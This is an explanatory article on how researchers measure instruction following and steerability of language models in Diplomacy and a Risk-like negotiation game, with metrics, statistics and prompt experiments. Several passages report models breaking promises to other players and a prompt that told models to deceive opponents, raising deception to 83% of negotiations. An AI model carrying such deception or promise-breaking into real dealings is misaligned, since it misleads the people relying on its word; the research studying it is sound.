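# Measuring instruction following and steerability of language models in multi-agent strategy games

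## What instruction following and steerability mean in a game of alliances

A language model's usefulness depends largely on whether its replies do what somebody asked for. Researchers usually check this with short tasks. IFEval, a well-known test from 2023, consists of small requirements that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. Other researchers have models play long games of negotiation and alliance, such as the board game Diplomacy, where they make promises and move armies for dozens of turns. The researchers change the prompt (the instructions, rules and game state a model receives before it acts) and record how the play changes.

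The results are hard to interpret because a model's play also depends on the wording of the prompt and on the software around the model. In addition, a model that plays differently after an instruction may have followed it, or may just have become better at the game.

### The rules of Diplomacy

Allan B. Calhamer designed Diplomacy in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. Seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Thirty-four provinces are supply centers. Russia starts with four, the other powers start with three each, and twelve start unowned. A power may keep as many armies and fleets as it has centers, so capturing a center lets it add a unit. A player who owns 18 centers at the end of a Fall turn wins. Games can also end in a draw among the survivors or at an agreed year.

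A game year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn, and each begins with negotiation. Players may address the whole table or speak privately with one rival. Under Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules*, nothing players say during negotiation is binding when they write orders. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the orders take effect at once, without dice.

A hold order keeps a unit where it is, and a move order sends it to a neighboring province. A support order lends the unit's strength to another unit, which may belong to another player, and a convoy order has a fleet carry an army across water. Only one unit may stand in a province. Every unit has a strength of one and each support adds one, so an unsupported army cannot push out another unsupported army. Players need help, which often has to come from a neighbor. Two other rules in Renegade Game Studios'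 *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) matter a good deal for experiments with language models. Support for an attack must name the exact move it helps, and a unit with an illegal order or no order holds.

In an invented Spring 1903 turn, Germany has an army in Burgundy, France has one next door in Marseilles, and England has one in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy. France privately asks England to support an attack on Burgundy, and England agrees. France orders "A Mar–Bur" (army in Marseilles to Burgundy). If England orders "A Bel S A Mar–Bur", the attack has a strength of two against one, and the German army must retreat or disband. If England orders its army to hold instead, the strengths are equal and nothing moves.

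England might also have meant to help but written "A Bel S A Par–Bur". That order names an army in Paris, so it does nothing for the army in Marseilles. Or England might have written the correct order, but a second German army attacked Belgium from the Ruhr in the same turn, which cuts the support even if the attack fails. The map looks the same after the lie, the mistaken order and the attack on Belgium, with the French army in Marseilles and the German one in Burgundy. Checking whether England kept its word therefore requires reading the orders as well as the map.

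### How a language model plays

Between the model and the game sits the harness, the software that shows a model the game, collects its messages and moves, and handles its errors. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, describe one that lets ordinary chat models play full-press Diplomacy, the version with free written negotiation, without special training. (No-press Diplomacy has no negotiation at all.)

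Their harness describes the board in text, listing who owns each center, where every unit stands, and each unit's neighboring provinces, nearest foreign units and nearest centers still to win. The model also receives its current goals, its rating of each rival on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, a private diary, the orders from earlier turns and its legal moves.

Negotiation comes next. In the version on the project page, *AI Diplomacy* by the online technology publication Every, each model may send up to five private or public messages per negotiation phase. Duffy and colleagues' harness requires these messages in a fixed, machine-readable format. After the talks, the model writes a summary for itself to use later. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, prints the full prompt for that summary, which includes a warning that the complete negotiation log will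 be absent when the model chooses its orders. A model may therefore break a promise because its summary left the promise out, without intending to deceive anyone. The model then writes its reasoning and a list of orders. If it takes longer than 30 seconds, breaks the format or gives an invalid order, the harness tries again. If that fails, the harness enters a hold order for the unit.

Tool access means the functions that a model may call while it plays, for instance to look up the board, check a move, take notes or run code. Duffy and colleagues print the legal moves in the prompt. If the model had to call a function to fetch them instead, it might play better or worse. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a test of an agent evaluates the model and its harness together, so a Diplomacy score reflects both.

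### Defining and measuring a response to instructions

Instruction following means doing what the prompt says, including the game's rules, the required answer format and any orders about how to play. Most tests of it score a reply as a pass or a fail. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* that such scores lose information. A reply that narrowly misses the request gets the same zero as one that misses it widely, and a single score doesn't show changes in things the user never mentioned.

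Steerability, the broader property, is how far and how precisely a model's behavior changes in the direction an instruction specifies, without unwanted changes elsewhere. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate it from what a model can produce at all. They take an output from a model and ask people to get the same model to reproduce it. The image and language models in their study all did poorly, even though they had already produced the outputs people were trying to get.

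Other researchers use "steerability" differently. *STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can adapt to the norms of particular Reddit communities. The best of 13 models reached about 65% accuracy, compared with 81% for human experts. In Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena*, Alex Duffy applies the word more loosely to Diplomacy, calling OpenAI's GPT-5 highly steerable because its results jumped once the prompt called for aggressive play.

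A jump in results is weak evidence of steerability, though, because it depends on where the model started. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore first records a base profile, which is the model's behavior with no steering. It then separates the effect of a baseline that already leans one way from the effect of resistance to moving even where there is room to move. In game experiments, the base profile comes from the baseline prompt, which gives minimal instructions and serves as the comparison for the other prompts.

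Three quantities cover most of what one would want to know: the change from the baseline, the shortfall from the requested amount, and any unrequested changes in other behavior. Suppose three invented models receive the instruction "Hold with one unit in five, and otherwise play as before." The experimenter counts hold orders and tracks the betrayal rate, the share of recorded promises that a player breaks with its next moves.

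| Invented model | Hold orders, baseline prompt | Hold orders, new prompt | Change | Shortfall from 20% | Betrayal rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 10 points | 20%, then 35% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 5 points | none | 20%, then 20% |
| C | 50% | 50% | none | 30 points | 20%, then 20% |

Only Model B did as it was told, although a ranking by amount of change alone would put Model A first. A stopped short of the target and also began to break more promises, which nobody had requested. C may have ignored the instruction or tried and failed to carry it out, and the table doesn't show which.

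Chang and colleagues give this a geometric form. They treat behavior as a point in a space with one axis for each thing they measure. Call the starting behavior z₀, the requested behavior z\* and the observed behavior ẑ. The steering error is the straight-line distance between ẑ and z\*. They split the error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

- miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ distance from z₀ to z\*
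- orthogonality = error at right angles to the request ÷ distance from z₀ to ẑ

Model A was asked to cut its hold orders by 30 points. It fell 10 points short, and its betrayal rate drifted by 15 points. With hold orders on one axis and the betrayal rate on the other, the steering error is √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points. Miscalibration is 10/30, or 0.33. The model moved √(20² + 15²) = 25 points in total, so orthogonality is 15/25, or 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no side effects and 1 means only side effects. Overshooting also counts as miscalibration: a model that cut its hold orders to 5% would have overshot the target by 15 points.

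The calculation depends on which axes the experimenter chooses, and it misses side effects on anything that isn't measured. The experimenter also has to judge whether a one-point change in hold orders should count as much as a one-point change in broken promises. Models' behavior varies from run to run, so the experimenter has to repeat the baseline several times to learn how large a difference chance alone produces.

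Chang and colleagues applied the measure to rewriting texts, a simpler task than Diplomacy. Their 2,048 requests asked for changes in reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Larger models came closer to the requested amount, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 to 0.455 between the small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Side effects barely improved, and the best median orthogonality in the Llama family was 0.718. When asked only to make a text harder to read, the large Llama 3.3 also made it more formal. Its steering error was higher on requests that conflicted with this habit, such as harder but less formal, than on requests that fit it (0.535 against 0.404). These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. A model that links hard words with formality could also link bold attacks with rude messages or broken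 promises, although an experiment on rewriting cannot show that it does.

Two newer benchmarks outside games are relevant to Diplomacy. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that control weakens as requests become more specific, which makes "play more boldly" an easier test than "hold with one unit in five". *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) evaluates steering methods whose strength researchers set with a numerical factor, and compares each steered model with the unsteered one on the same prompts. It includes IFEval among its measures of side effects because pushing a model toward one behavior could damage its general ability to follow instructions. The equivalent check in Diplomacy is whether a model prompted to play aggressively still writes legal orders.

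### Four kinds of behavior that researchers measure

Experiments with Diplomacy measure several kinds of behavior that are easy to confuse. The simplest is obeying rules and formats, since the game engine can check whether the model wrote a legal order in the required notation.

How well a model follows strategic advice is harder to score, because good advice has exceptions. A player told to expand and avoid hold orders may still need to hold with the one army guarding its last center. Perfect compliance would be bad play in that case, so a sensible measure has to allow for such exceptions.

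Evaluators need to look at the whole game to judge whether a model keeps to an assigned role or goal. A persona prompt tells the model to play as a particular character, such as a cautious monarch or a loyal friend of Italy. The model might stay in character for three game years and then drift as its position gets worse, so one fitting message in 1901 is little evidence that it will keep to the role.

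Keeping promises to other players counts as instruction following only if the prompt asks for it. When England promises to support France, the model playing England makes that commitment. The user did not order it, and the rules do not enforce it. The harness of Duffy and colleagues even has the model note, in its summary after the talks, which agreed moves it intends to carry out. Their separate count of broken promises measures how reliable a model is toward other players. If the prompt said "keep every agreement you make", the same broken promises would also be failures to follow instructions.

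Rivals' messages appear in the same prompt as the user's instructions, and some read like commands. Only directions from the person who set the model to play count as instructions here, so a model that gives up a province because Russia demanded it has yielded to an opponent rather than followed an instruction.

### Would not, or could not

The main difficulty is telling whether a model that plays badly ignored its instructions or was unable to carry them out. In the 2025 version of *Democratizing Diplomacy*, for example, the standard system prompt, the fixed text at the start of a model's instructions, includes the line "Avoid passive hold moves", and the prompt for orders includes a note that holds tend to be wasted. Many models, especially small ones, still gave hold orders more than half the time.

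The high rate of hold orders could reflect disobedience, but also trouble with the game's mechanics. In the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders, and most models gave more invalid orders as they controlled more units, though OpenAI's o3 was a notable exception. A model that cannot find a useful move or write a valid support order can simply order the unit to hold, and the harness also enters a hold order when the retries fail. A unit may therefore hold because the model disregarded the advice, saw no way to act on it, or got the notation wrong. The high rate also doesn't prove that the advice had no effect, since the models might have held even more often without it. To find out, an experimenter would have to remove the advice and run the games again.

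One way to test whether a model can follow an instruction is to ask many times. Chang and colleagues drew up to 128 rewrites per request from the small Llama 3.1 and kept the one with the lowest steering error. The best of four attempts had a lower median error (0.404) than a single attempt by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4.1 (0.429), so the small model could produce what users asked for but rarely did on the first try. In Diplomacy, the same test would mean asking for orders a hundred times from one position. If the model produces legal orders that comply with the instruction even a few times, it has the ability. If it never does, it may still have the ability, because a model that can comply but consistently refuses would produce the same results.

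Researchers can also rule out impossible tasks in advance. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) require every task in *OCTOBENCH*, a test of coding agents, to be one that a capable agent could carry out, so that a failure reflects a lack of compliance. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for the same reason. It describes a task that asked for a script without specifying a file location, although the grader checked only one, so an agent could follow the instructions and still fail. The instruction "Capture a supply center this turn" is just as unfair in a position where no order can achieve it.

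Improved play can also be mistaken for instruction following. Telling a model that holds tend to be wasted orders is advice, but it also teaches the model a fact about the game, and a weak player may improve for that reason. Better results after such a prompt are therefore not clear evidence of obedience. An instruction that hurts the player would be a better test, because greater skill would not easily explain why a model left a center undefended when told to.

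### Why use long games at all

Games cost much more to run than single-turn tests. In the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues, 20 matches cost from $15 for a small Mistral model to $250 for o3. The reason to run games anyway is that many instructions are supposed to last, and a test with one prompt and one reply cannot show whether a model keeps following them. Chang and colleagues and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* test only single replies, and both papers list this as a limitation.

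The gap between passing individual checks and completing a whole task without a violation can be large. Ding and colleagues gave coding agents tasks with about 33 separate checks each, drawn from several sources of instructions that stayed in force throughout. Eight models passed between 80% and 86% of the individual checks, on average, but completed only 10% to 28% of tasks without a violation. The failures must have clustered in certain tasks, because a model that passed each of 33 checks independently with a probability of 86% would pass all of them less than 1% of the time. A Diplomacy match that runs to the end of 1925 has 50 turns with movement orders. A model that obeys an instruction with a probability of 98% on each turn, independently, would complete such a match without a lapse about 36% of the time.

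Mistakes also compound in long games, as Anthropic notes they do for agents in general. A bad order in 1901 can leave a power with fewer units in 1903 and fewer choices after that. Over those years, six opponents offer bargains, threaten and lie, and each may give the model a reason to abandon what the user asked for. Duffy and colleagues add that the open-ended play leaves little for a model to memorize, while the fixed rules still produce an objective result.

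Besides costing money, matches make it harder to control the comparison between prompts. Once two matches under different prompts diverge by a single move, the models no longer face the same decisions, and a difference in hold orders in 1910 may come from the prompt or from the position on the board. Duffy and colleagues limit the problem by always having the tested model play France against six copies of the same opponent. This makes the starting conditions equal but doesn't stop the matches from diverging afterward.

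## Whole matches played under different prompts

The most direct way to measure a prompt's effect is to play complete matches with different prompts and compare the results. *Democratizing Diplomacy* provides a standard match for such comparisons. The tested model plays France, and six copies of Devstral-Small, an open 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, play the other powers. The players negotiate for three rounds before each set of orders, and the match stops at the end of game year 1925. Each tested model plays 20 matches.

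A model of Devstral-Small's size can finish a match for about $1, but it is a weak opponent, and several of the results below may depend on that weakness.

### The text view of the board

The first version of the harness hardly worked. In *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*, Duffy (2025) recalls that the team first converted the map into tables of every territory, unit and possible move, which grew longer each turn. Games froze, and the models took random actions, many of them illegal. Sam Paech, a collaborator, asked whether a person could play from the same text, and the answer was no. The team then rewrote the description in plain text and added the relationship ratings and diaries. Someone who tested the models only with the tables could easily have concluded that the models ignore rules.

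The 2025 version of *Democratizing Diplomacy* shows the new entry for a Russian fleet in Sevastopol. The entry gives a route to each of the nearest foreign units and centers and, below each possible move, lists units that could support it. The model doesn't have to work out from a list of borders that a Turkish fleet in Ankara is two steps away.

A harness that interprets the map for the model can also give it false information. The paper's sample entry for an Italian army in Venice lists Tyrolia as an unclaimed supply center, although the standard map has no center there. The error may appear only in the sample. If it also occurred in real matches, a model that moved to Tyrolia to capture the center would have acted sensibly on the information in its prompt but gained no supply center.

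### How the game score works

Duffy and colleagues reduce each match to one number:

game score = last year alive + supply centers in that year + (final year − year of victory, for a winner only)

The published averages run from about 29 to 41, so the formula must count years from 1900, with 1925 as 25. If France loses its last center in 1912, it scores 12 + 0 = 12. If it survives to the end of 1925 with nine centers, it scores 25 + 9 = 34. If it wins in 1915 with 18 centers, it gets the full 25 for survival because it was never eliminated, plus 18 for its centers and 10 for winning ten years early, for a total of 53.

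Under this formula, an extra center is worth as much as an extra year of survival. France scores 28 points if it holds only its three starting centers until 1925. Winning in the final year with 18 centers earns 43 points, only one more than surviving with 17. Yet the prompt for orders in the paper's appendix sets the goal of controlling 18 supply centers and includes the sentence "Nothing else will do." A model can therefore raise its score a good deal without achieving the goal in its prompt.

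The 2025 version lists these averages beside each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one:

| Model | Chatbot Arena rating | Diplomacy score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 1451 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot AI) | 1420 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 1409 | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 1396 | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
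| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 1330 | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 1316 | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 1397 | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A (Cohere) | 1345 | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano (OpenAI) | 1319 | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B (Alibaba) | 1329 | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 (Mistral) | 1349 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 1340 | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Newer models have replaced all twelve, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. The amount of noise in it still matters to anyone who wants to compare prompts this way.

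The paper doesn't define the numbers after the ± signs. They are probably 95% confidence intervals, because treating them that way gives the p-value of 0.79 that the paper reports for the gap between o3 and Kimi-K2. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.) If they are, a strong model's score varies from match to match with a standard deviation of about seven points, equivalent to seven supply centers.

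With 20 matches each, two strong models or two prompts must differ by four or five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. An experimenter would need about 200 matches per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. At the paper's price of $250 for 20 matches with o3, that would cost about $2,500 per prompt. Weak models are easier to measure. Gemma's scores have a standard deviation of only about two points, perhaps because it rarely got far from its starting position.

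The Diplomacy averages correlate with the Arena ratings at r = 0.651, so the ratings account for about 42% of the variation in the averages. With only twelve models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Some models are clear exceptions, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which had the lowest Arena rating of the group but came sixth at Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that the benchmark ranks models sensibly by ability. That seems fair, but every model played under the same kind of prompt, so the ranking doesn't measure how much a different prompt would change any model's performance.

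### Three prompts that push for attack

Duffy and colleagues noticed that models gave a great many wasteful hold orders, which they tentatively attribute to a lack of Diplomacy strategy in the training data. They rewrote the prompt in three versions, each encouraging attack more strongly than the last.

V1 told the model to support its own attacks first and its allies' moves second. V2 discouraged caution, stating that nearly every hold is a wasted turn and that even a failed move forces an enemy to defend. V3 was much blunter. It included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE", called the model's units "conquistadors, not castle guards" and gave more examples of support orders. It also told the model to state how many centers it would capture and that the number must be above zero.

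Mistral-Small's hold orders fell with each version. The table applies the measures of change and shortfall to them, taking a target of zero holds:

| Prompt | Hold orders | Change from baseline | Shortfall from 0% | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.9% | | 58.9 points | |
| V1 | 45.8% | 13.1 points | 45.8 points | 0.78 |
| V2 | 40.8% | 18.1 points | 40.8 points | 0.69 |
| V3 | 24.1% | 34.8 points | 24.1 points | 0.41 |

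Under V3 the model's hold rate fell by a little more than half. Zero is only a guess at the rate the prompts requested, since none of the quoted lines names a percentage. The quoted part of V1 doesn't mention holds, and "nearly every hold" in V2 leaves room for some. Zero would also be bad play, and if good play needed holds 10% of the time, V3's miscalibration would be 0.29 instead of 0.41. Without a stated target, researchers can measure how much the hold rate changed but can't say how many of the remaining holds count as disobedience.

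The prompts labeled baseline in the appendix already include the instruction to "Expand aggressively", along with the advice against holding. If Mistral-Small's 58.9% came from those prompts, the experiment compared mild encouragement to be aggressive with strong encouragement, and didn't test how the model plays without any.

Some of the fall in holds may come from fewer failed orders rather than a greater willingness to attack, since failed orders turn into holds and a prompt that teaches the notation will prevent some failures. V3 included more examples of support orders, and Duffy and colleagues report that Mistral-Small's success rate with supports rose by 18% under it. Move orders also succeeded more often with each version, in all the models they tested. These improvements make the hold rate harder to interpret as a measure of obedience.

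These figures also don't show whether the prompts had side effects. They cover only orders and their success, not whether a model told to attack also began to threaten its neighbors or break more promises. Even if it did, the prompt might be only an indirect cause. In the paper's other matches, models sent more aggressive messages as they acquired more units. Most also rated their rivals as worse enemies as they gained centers, with Claude Opus 4 the exception. A prompt that helps a model win territory could therefore make it more hostile simply by improving its position, and an experimenter can't separate that from the prompt's direct effect using whole matches.

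### What ten matches can prove

Devstral-Small, playing France, won 3 of 10 matches with the baseline prompt and 9 of 10 with V3. With V3, it also captured nearly twice as many centers. Its opponents in the standard match are copies of the same model, so a better model doesn't explain the gain.

With ten matches per prompt, luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference in wins. If the prompt had no effect on winning, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The size of the effect is still uncertain, since a 95% interval for the improvement runs from roughly 17 to 81 percentage points.

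The two findings don't establish that fewer holds led to more wins, because the published hold rates are for Mistral-Small and the wins are for Devstral-Small. The figures don't show that the matches with fewer holds were the ones France won.

The opponents probably also matter. Since small models hold so often, a France that attacks everywhere will do well against them. France might lose matches with the same prompt against players who attack an undefended border. Duffy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only France, stopped play in 1925 and used opponents that may not represent the full range of strategic play.

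Two matches in the paper's appendix show how much a model's behavior can depend on its opponent. Kimi-K2, playing France against an Italy run by Devstral-Small, demanded that Italy pull back its armies. Italy complied, and France invaded anyway in 1908. When Kimi-K2 played Turkey against a Russia run by o3, it agreed to hand over Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, even though it could have defended its position. Russia eliminated Turkey by the end of 1905. These are only anecdotes, and Kimi-K2 was also playing different powers. Still, a benchmark with only weak opponents would have shown only Kimi-K2's aggressive behavior.

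### GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4

In August 2025 the team compared baseline and aggressive prompts on newer models, again over 20 matches as France against weaker opponents. According to Every, the aggressive prompt turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". The best model under the baseline prompt was the version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that can read up to a million tokens (word fragments) at once, while o3 led overall. The article shows the scores in a chart but gives no figures for GPT-5 in the text.

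Alex Duffy thinks GPT-5 is highly steerable, while Claude is fast and consistent. But the aggressive prompt told the model to attack and explained why attacking works. GPT-5's jump could mean that it follows instructions closely, or that it started with a poor idea of how to play Diplomacy that the prompt corrected.

Claude's scores also started high, so a small gain would not have shown that it resisted the prompt. A reader commented under the article that Claude's best and average scores also looked higher with the aggressive prompt, though its scores varied much more. This suggests that the two models may have differed less than the article implies.

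A fairer test would separate the advice from the order. One group of matches would use a prompt with the facts about holding but no demand to attack, a second would use the demand without the facts, a third both, and a fourth neither. If the facts alone produced most of GPT-5's gain, that gain would mostly reflect knowledge the model had lacked. The test should also include counts of attacks and holds, because a prompt asking for aggression should be judged by how aggressively the model plays. A prompt asking for extreme caution could show whether the model follows an instruction that hurts its play. The published comparison includes none of this, so "steerable" is a stronger description than the evidence supports.

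Duffy also writes that the improvement shows how a model will respond to real-world tasks, and recommends GPT-5 for someone with time to craft a great prompt and Claude for someone in a hurry. That could be true, but the article tests no work tasks. The closest outside evidence is the correlation with Chatbot Arena, which concerns scores under baseline prompts rather than gains from better ones. Testing the claim would require measuring how much each of a dozen or so models gains from a better prompt, both in Diplomacy and in a work task such as report writing or customer service, and checking whether the models that gain most in the game also gain most on the work task.

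Contests could supply some of the missing data. Good Start Labs, where Duffy works, publishes leaderboards and runs tournaments that people enter by writing prompts and strategies. A leaderboard with a single score per model can't show steerability, because it doesn't compare results under different prompts. A tournament where all entrants had to use the same model would show how much the wording matters, although only for prompts meant to win.

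### Does negotiation hold o3 back?

Changing the rules while keeping the model fixed can also show what drives its play. Duffy and colleagues noticed that other powers still rated o3 well after it had built a large army, while Kimi-K2, which scored almost as high, was much less popular. They suspected that o3's good relationships slowed it down by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies, so they reran the benchmark in no-press mode, which removes negotiation. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points (p = 0.79) with negotiation to 3.1 points (p = 0.021) without it.

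If this interpretation is right, commitments to rivals can make a model follow its user's instructions less closely, since the prompt tells it to reach 18 centers and it spares its allies instead. The harness's relationship ratings might encourage this.

The evidence is thin, though. A gap that is significant in one condition and not in the other doesn't show that the gap changed significantly. It grew by 2.45 points, and the reported p-values imply a standard error for that change of about 2.7 points, so the growth could easily be chance. Another explanation fits the numbers equally well. Kimi-K2 was good at bullying weak opponents, at least in the match against Italy, and a ban on messages would remove that advantage. The gap would then widen because Kimi-K2 got worse, without any change in o3. Comparing how often o3 passed up undefended centers belonging to allies and to enemies would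 test the idea more directly than the final score does.

### Prompts for negotiators in Cooperate to Compete

Diplomacy is hard enough that a model may fail because it can't plan moves, whatever negotiation instructions it is given. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simpler game to reduce that problem. It resembles the board game Risk but has only four players and 12 territories. Ten territories form four regions, and the other two are chokepoints between them. Each player has a secret objective to control two regions on opposite corners of the board, and the first to do so wins.

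Players take turns, see only the territories they own or border, and settle attacks with dice. Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. A player may also place up to two armies per turn on an opponent's territory, so allies can promise each other armies. As in Diplomacy, the rules don't enforce deals.

The researchers recruited 40 students and faculty members from their university, UC Berkeley, who played 82 games, each against three models. They then replayed the 82 starting positions with models in all four seats, using six models that ranged from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The baseline is the average across these assignments of models to seats. Humans won 41.5% of their games, while the baseline models won 22.0% from the same positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested separately, won 44.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable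 from the human win rate.

Humans were less agreeable negotiators than the baseline models. They closed a deal in 73.5% of their negotiations, according to the paper's detailed results (another passage gives 83.5%), while the models closed 94.0%. When humans reached a deal, they had accepted the first proposal 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the models, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). Humans also offered to send armies much less often, 0.06 times per deal compared with 0.38 for the models.

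Humans carried out 65.4% of what they had agreed to do, compared with 77.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 70.2% for the baseline models. The paper's abstract describes humans as significantly less reliable partners than models, but that is true only of the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between humans and the baseline models could well be chance (p = 0.43).

O'Neill and colleagues then turned these differences into prompts. They gave the tested player a few sentences of extra guidance and ran each version from 162 starting positions. One prompt told it to choose one partner at the start and return to that partner every turn, whatever happened. Another told it to propose deals in its own favor even if the other side might refuse. A third told it to ask for armies, and a fourth to deceive "when necessary". Without extra guidance, the models won 22.2% of these games.

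| Added guidance | Behavior measured | Without guidance | With guidance | Win rate | p-value for wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one partner | Different opponents approached | 1.51 | 1.20 | 16.7% | 0.10 |
| Negotiate aggressively | Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 68.5% | 51.5% | 30.9% | 0.024 |
| Seek support | Promises of armies received per deal | 0.29 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 0.041 |
| Deceive | Negotiations with deception | 21.1% | 83.0% | 32.7% | 0.017 |

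This is better evidence of steerability than the Diplomacy matches, because the researchers measured both wins and the behavior each prompt asked for. All four behaviors changed in the requested direction, with p-values far below 0.001.

The single-partner prompt didn't help the models win, and may have hurt them, so greater skill can't explain why they complied. The prompt also sets a clear target of one partner, so the shortfall can be calculated. The models moved 0.31 of the required 0.51, for a miscalibration of 0.39. Some of that shortfall may be unavoidable, since a player whose partner has been eliminated has to find another or stop talking.

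The effects on win rate are less certain than the changes in behavior. O'Neill and colleagues also ran a version in which the tested player couldn't negotiate at all, and its win rate fell to 12.3% (p = 0.013). This brings the number of comparisons with the same baseline to five, which makes it more likely that at least one looks significant by chance. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which would require a p-value below 0.01, and none of the five win rates meets it. The improvement from 22.2% to 32.7%, or from 36 wins to 53, is probably real, but it needs to be replicated.

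The prompts also changed behavior that they didn't mention. Models told to negotiate aggressively deceived their opponents in 30.3% of negotiations, up from 21.1%, and carried out 63.9% of their agreements, down from 70.6%. If the axes are deals accepted without a counteroffer, deception and follow-through, the aggressive prompt's orthogonality is about 0.56. The deception prompt does better, at about 0.18, even if the extra broken agreements count as a side effect. Under the prompt to keep one partner, deception fell to 7.4% and follow-through rose to 77.0%.

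"When necessary" doesn't specify how much to deceive, so it's unclear whether the jump in deception to 83.0% follows the instruction or far overshoots it. The measure may also exaggerate the change. GPT-5.2 judged whether each negotiation involved deception, and it could read the private reasons written by the player who opened the conversation. A model told to deceive may describe ordinary salesmanship as deception in those notes, and the judge would then count it. Follow-through, which a program calculates from the players' actions, fell by only 8.4 points.

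Like the aggressive Diplomacy prompts, three of these four contain strategic advice drawn from watching a group of players who won more often, so a higher win rate could reflect good advice. The results are also averages over six models of very different strength, so they don't show whether some followed the guidance closely while others ignored it.

Finally, the models under test bargained with other models, which accepted nearly every deal. An agent that makes greedy proposals or lies freely will do well against them. O'Neill and colleagues did not test the modified agents against people, who walked away from deals more often and conceded less when they agreed.

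## Single decisions replayed many times

Matches under different prompts soon reach different positions, so a difference in play may come from the position rather than the prompt. Critical State Analysis, a method from *Democratizing Diplomacy*, avoids this by replaying one saved moment of a game many times and changing only one thing.

### How Critical State Analysis works

The experimenter saves or builds a position, along with the information the models need, such as the powers' ratings of one another. The models play one phase from that position, then the game resets and they play it again. Duffy and colleagues repeat a phase between 30 and 120 times. They then change one thing, such as a paragraph of the prompt, repeat the phase the same number of times, and compare how often an outcome occurs.

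Replaying a single decision many times takes about 1/80 of the tokens needed to play the same number of matches to 1930. A match of that length has 60 turns with movement orders and up to 30 winters in which powers add or remove units, and each replay covers only one of these. An experiment with 120 replays costs less than $10, about as much as ten whole matches with a small model.

The number of replays limits how small an effect the experimenter can detect. If a behavior occurs in about half of all replays, 120 replays per prompt give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 18 percentage points. With 30 per prompt, the difference must be about 36 points for the same chance of detection.

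The experimenter also needs replays in which nothing changes, because otherwise ordinary randomness can be mistaken for an effect of the change being tested. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, used a similar method in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify and vote out hidden werewolves. They saved 30 games at the start of each day and ran 4,335 replays, most of them with one player's messages reworded. Even without any rewording, 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of the night actions differed from the original game. Simpler or more elaborate wording changed about 4 percentage points more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, but that difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

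Replaying one phase misses behavior that only appears over many phases, which is much of the reason to run long games. For example, compliance with an instruction may fade over a match, or a model may leave a promise out of its diary and break it two game years later. *GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that play computer games, reports that weaker models are more likely to forget which actions are available during long interactions.

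Each replay also stops before the decision's later consequences appear. An attack that captures a center this turn may leave the player's home undefended next year, but the replay records only the capture. Replaying one position 120 times also provides evidence about only that position, so a prompt that helps France with six units might not help Turkey with two.

### Three changes that made more orders succeed

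Duffy and colleagues used the method to test which prompt changes help a weak model write orders. Devstral-Small played all the powers in the same saved phase, and the researchers measured the share of orders that succeeded. Three changes helped, and combining them worked best. The paper shows the size of the gains only in a chart.

One change added a short summary of the possible moves to the prompt, which already listed them within a long description of the board. More orders succeeded, even though the summary contained no new information or instructions. This suggests that the model's errors came from trouble finding the moves in a long text rather than deliberate disregard for the rules.

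Another was to explain what support orders are for and give 12 examples. This raised the overall success rate, but almost all of the gain came from move orders, and the success rate of support orders barely changed. Perhaps the model attempted more supports. Even if the same share of them failed, more moves would then have had the extra strength they needed. (Mistral-Small's supports did improve under the most aggressive of the three prompts in the whole-match experiments, but that prompt changed many things at once.)

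Success is a less direct measure than legality, because a legal move fails if another unit blocks it. Every power used the changed prompt, so some orders may also have succeeded because neighboring powers played differently.

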